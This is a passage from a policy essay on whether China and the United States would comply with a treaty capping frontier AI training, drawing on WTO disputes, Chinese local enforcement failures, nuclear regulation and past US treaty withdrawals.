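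Exporters notice a new tariff or quota immediately, so these breaches were found in almost no time, but getting China to stop took years. WTO rulings also don't normally require a government to pay for past damage, so China could protect an industry until the last appeal and then comply. A three-year dispute over AI would be disastrous, because the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year and at that pace would grow 125-fold before the panel's decision took effect.

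Complying with a ruling may also change very little. In 2012, a WTO panel found that China had unfairly favored its own bank card network, UnionPay, over foreign companies. Beijing changed its rules, but American Express did not get a license to process payments in Chinese currency until 2020, by which time most Chinese shoppers were paying by phone. China also removed its export duties on rare earths but kept the underlying policy. In 2016, the United States complained that China still had similar duties on other metals.

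Many American complaints concern practices that are harder to bring before a panel, such as cheap loans from state banks or informal pressure on foreign companies to share technology. Dodge and Hochberg add that China uses its national power to deter other countries from enforcing the rules. This is partly true. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China put duties of about 80 percent on Australian barley and described them as a response to unfair pricing. Australia brought a case anyway, and China lifted the duties in 2023, shortly before the ruling was expected to be published.

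The instrumental reading explains most of this. China needs open markets abroad, so it obeys the rulings that others can enforce and looks for ways around their purpose. But this reading doesn't easily explain how China responded when the WTO's appeals court stopped working at the end of 2019. The United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so any country that lost a case could appeal to a court that couldn't hear it and ignore the ruling. A government interested only in avoiding constraints would hardly have given up that option, but in 2020 China joined the European Union and others in a substitute system of appeals. In 2025 it lost a patent case there to the EU.

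The socialization reading predicts that China would stay after the United States walked away. By then, trade lawyers in the commerce ministry had spent almost twenty years arguing cases in Geneva, much like the arms control specialists in Johnston's account. But China is also the world's largest exporter of goods and gains a lot from a system in which other countries have to obey rulings. The case is therefore modest evidence for socialization, and better evidence that China will stay in a demanding agreement that benefits it.

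Legalistic evasion would probably be the most common kind of breach of an AI treaty. China Focus notes that China restricted rare earths again in 2025, this time in response to American pressure and on national security grounds. If an AI treaty allowed unreviewed national security exceptions, governments could similarly use them to exempt training runs from the limits.

### Laboratories and their local protectors

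*A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group Control AI, would ban the most powerful models for 20 years. National regulators, independent of politicians, would license training above certain levels of compute. They could stop a training run, withdraw a company's licence or dissolve the company.

According to a critique of the plan based on Chinese politics, compliance would probably weaken even if Beijing signed in good faith. China has no regulators who can defy the Communist Party. An AI regulator might begin by following the treaty, then overlook a small underreported training run because a ministry or a well-connected company asked it to, and eventually become unable or unwilling to stop a large one. AI enforcement in China already tends to come in campaigns that follow the party's priorities.

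Local governments are the next weak point. Their leaders win promotion through growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled air monitors to protect their factories. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Scientists later traced most of China's new CFC-11 emissions to the same two provinces.

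Companies might also evade the rules without any official's help. The critique describes a hypothetical laboratory that trains several smaller models, each below the licensing threshold, passes a basic audit and then combines them into a much stronger system. As a case where a company's internal controls failed, it cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose app exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect data and interfere with rivals. American companies could also combine models this way, but their employees could more easily complain in public, and courts could more easily make the companies pay.

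The proposed remedy is to stop relying on regulators being independent. In civil nuclear power, Chinese regulators answer to party-led ministries but have competent staff and work with international inspectors, and most observers consider the result a success. An AI treaty could similarly require central inspection teams and direct international checks. It could call some of these checks training and technical support, so that local officials don't lose face. The party committees inside technology companies might even help, if the party wanted the limit to work.

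Limits on frontier AI would be easier to enforce than they sound because few companies are involved. China Focus contrasts the two dozen or so organizations at the frontier with the 50,000 exporters that American trade controls had to deal with, and notes that governments can summon the heads of AI laboratories by name. Alibaba can't hide the way a foam workshop can behind a seafood business, though it might conceal a data centre. This advantage will shrink as more companies become able to train strong models.

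Central control makes local cheating less likely but central cheating easier, since the officials who can force every company to comply can also order one of them not to. According to the critique, Beijing will be more tempted to cheat as China learns to make its own advanced chips, because losing access to foreign ones would no longer be much of a punishment. If so, Beijing is less likely to order cheating in the first years of a cap than later, while companies and local officials might cheat from the start.

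### Whether Washington would stay

Beijing worries about the United States too, though more about open withdrawal than secret cheating. Chinese diplomats often accuse Washington of quitting agreements when they become inconvenient. The United States left the treaty on missile defenses in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies agreement on surveillance flights in 2020. It left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

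Washington left the missile treaty after accusing Russia of breaking it, and its NATO allies agreed with the accusation. The withdrawal from the Iran deal is the most troubling for China. Beijing had helped negotiate the deal, and international inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept its nuclear commitments when President Trump pulled out. The United States then imposed new sanctions on Iran, and on Chinese companies for buying or shipping Iranian oil.

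American law offers China little protection against a US withdrawal from an AI treaty. In 1979 President Carter ended the American defense treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him. China welcomed that withdrawal, but a later president could end an AI treaty just as easily. Congress could make leaving harder by writing the limit into domestic law, although a later Congress could repeal that law. The Senate might also never approve the treaty, just as it has never approved the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

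An open withdrawal is less dangerous than a secret breach if the other side has enough notice, because it can then resume training too. Withdrawing would also hurt China, because Washington would keep what it had learned when China registered its small data centres, admitted to its smuggled chips and let Americans study Huawei's output. China would also be weaker in a new race, since American companies could restart with several times as many chips.

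A cautious Chinese negotiator would want the United States to move first, perhaps by delivering advanced chips before China opened its most sensitive sites. American critics would see that as proof that China meant to take the chips and cheat. A treaty could divide the exchange into smaller steps, with a few chip shipments for each group of sites, so that neither country would lose much if the other stopped.
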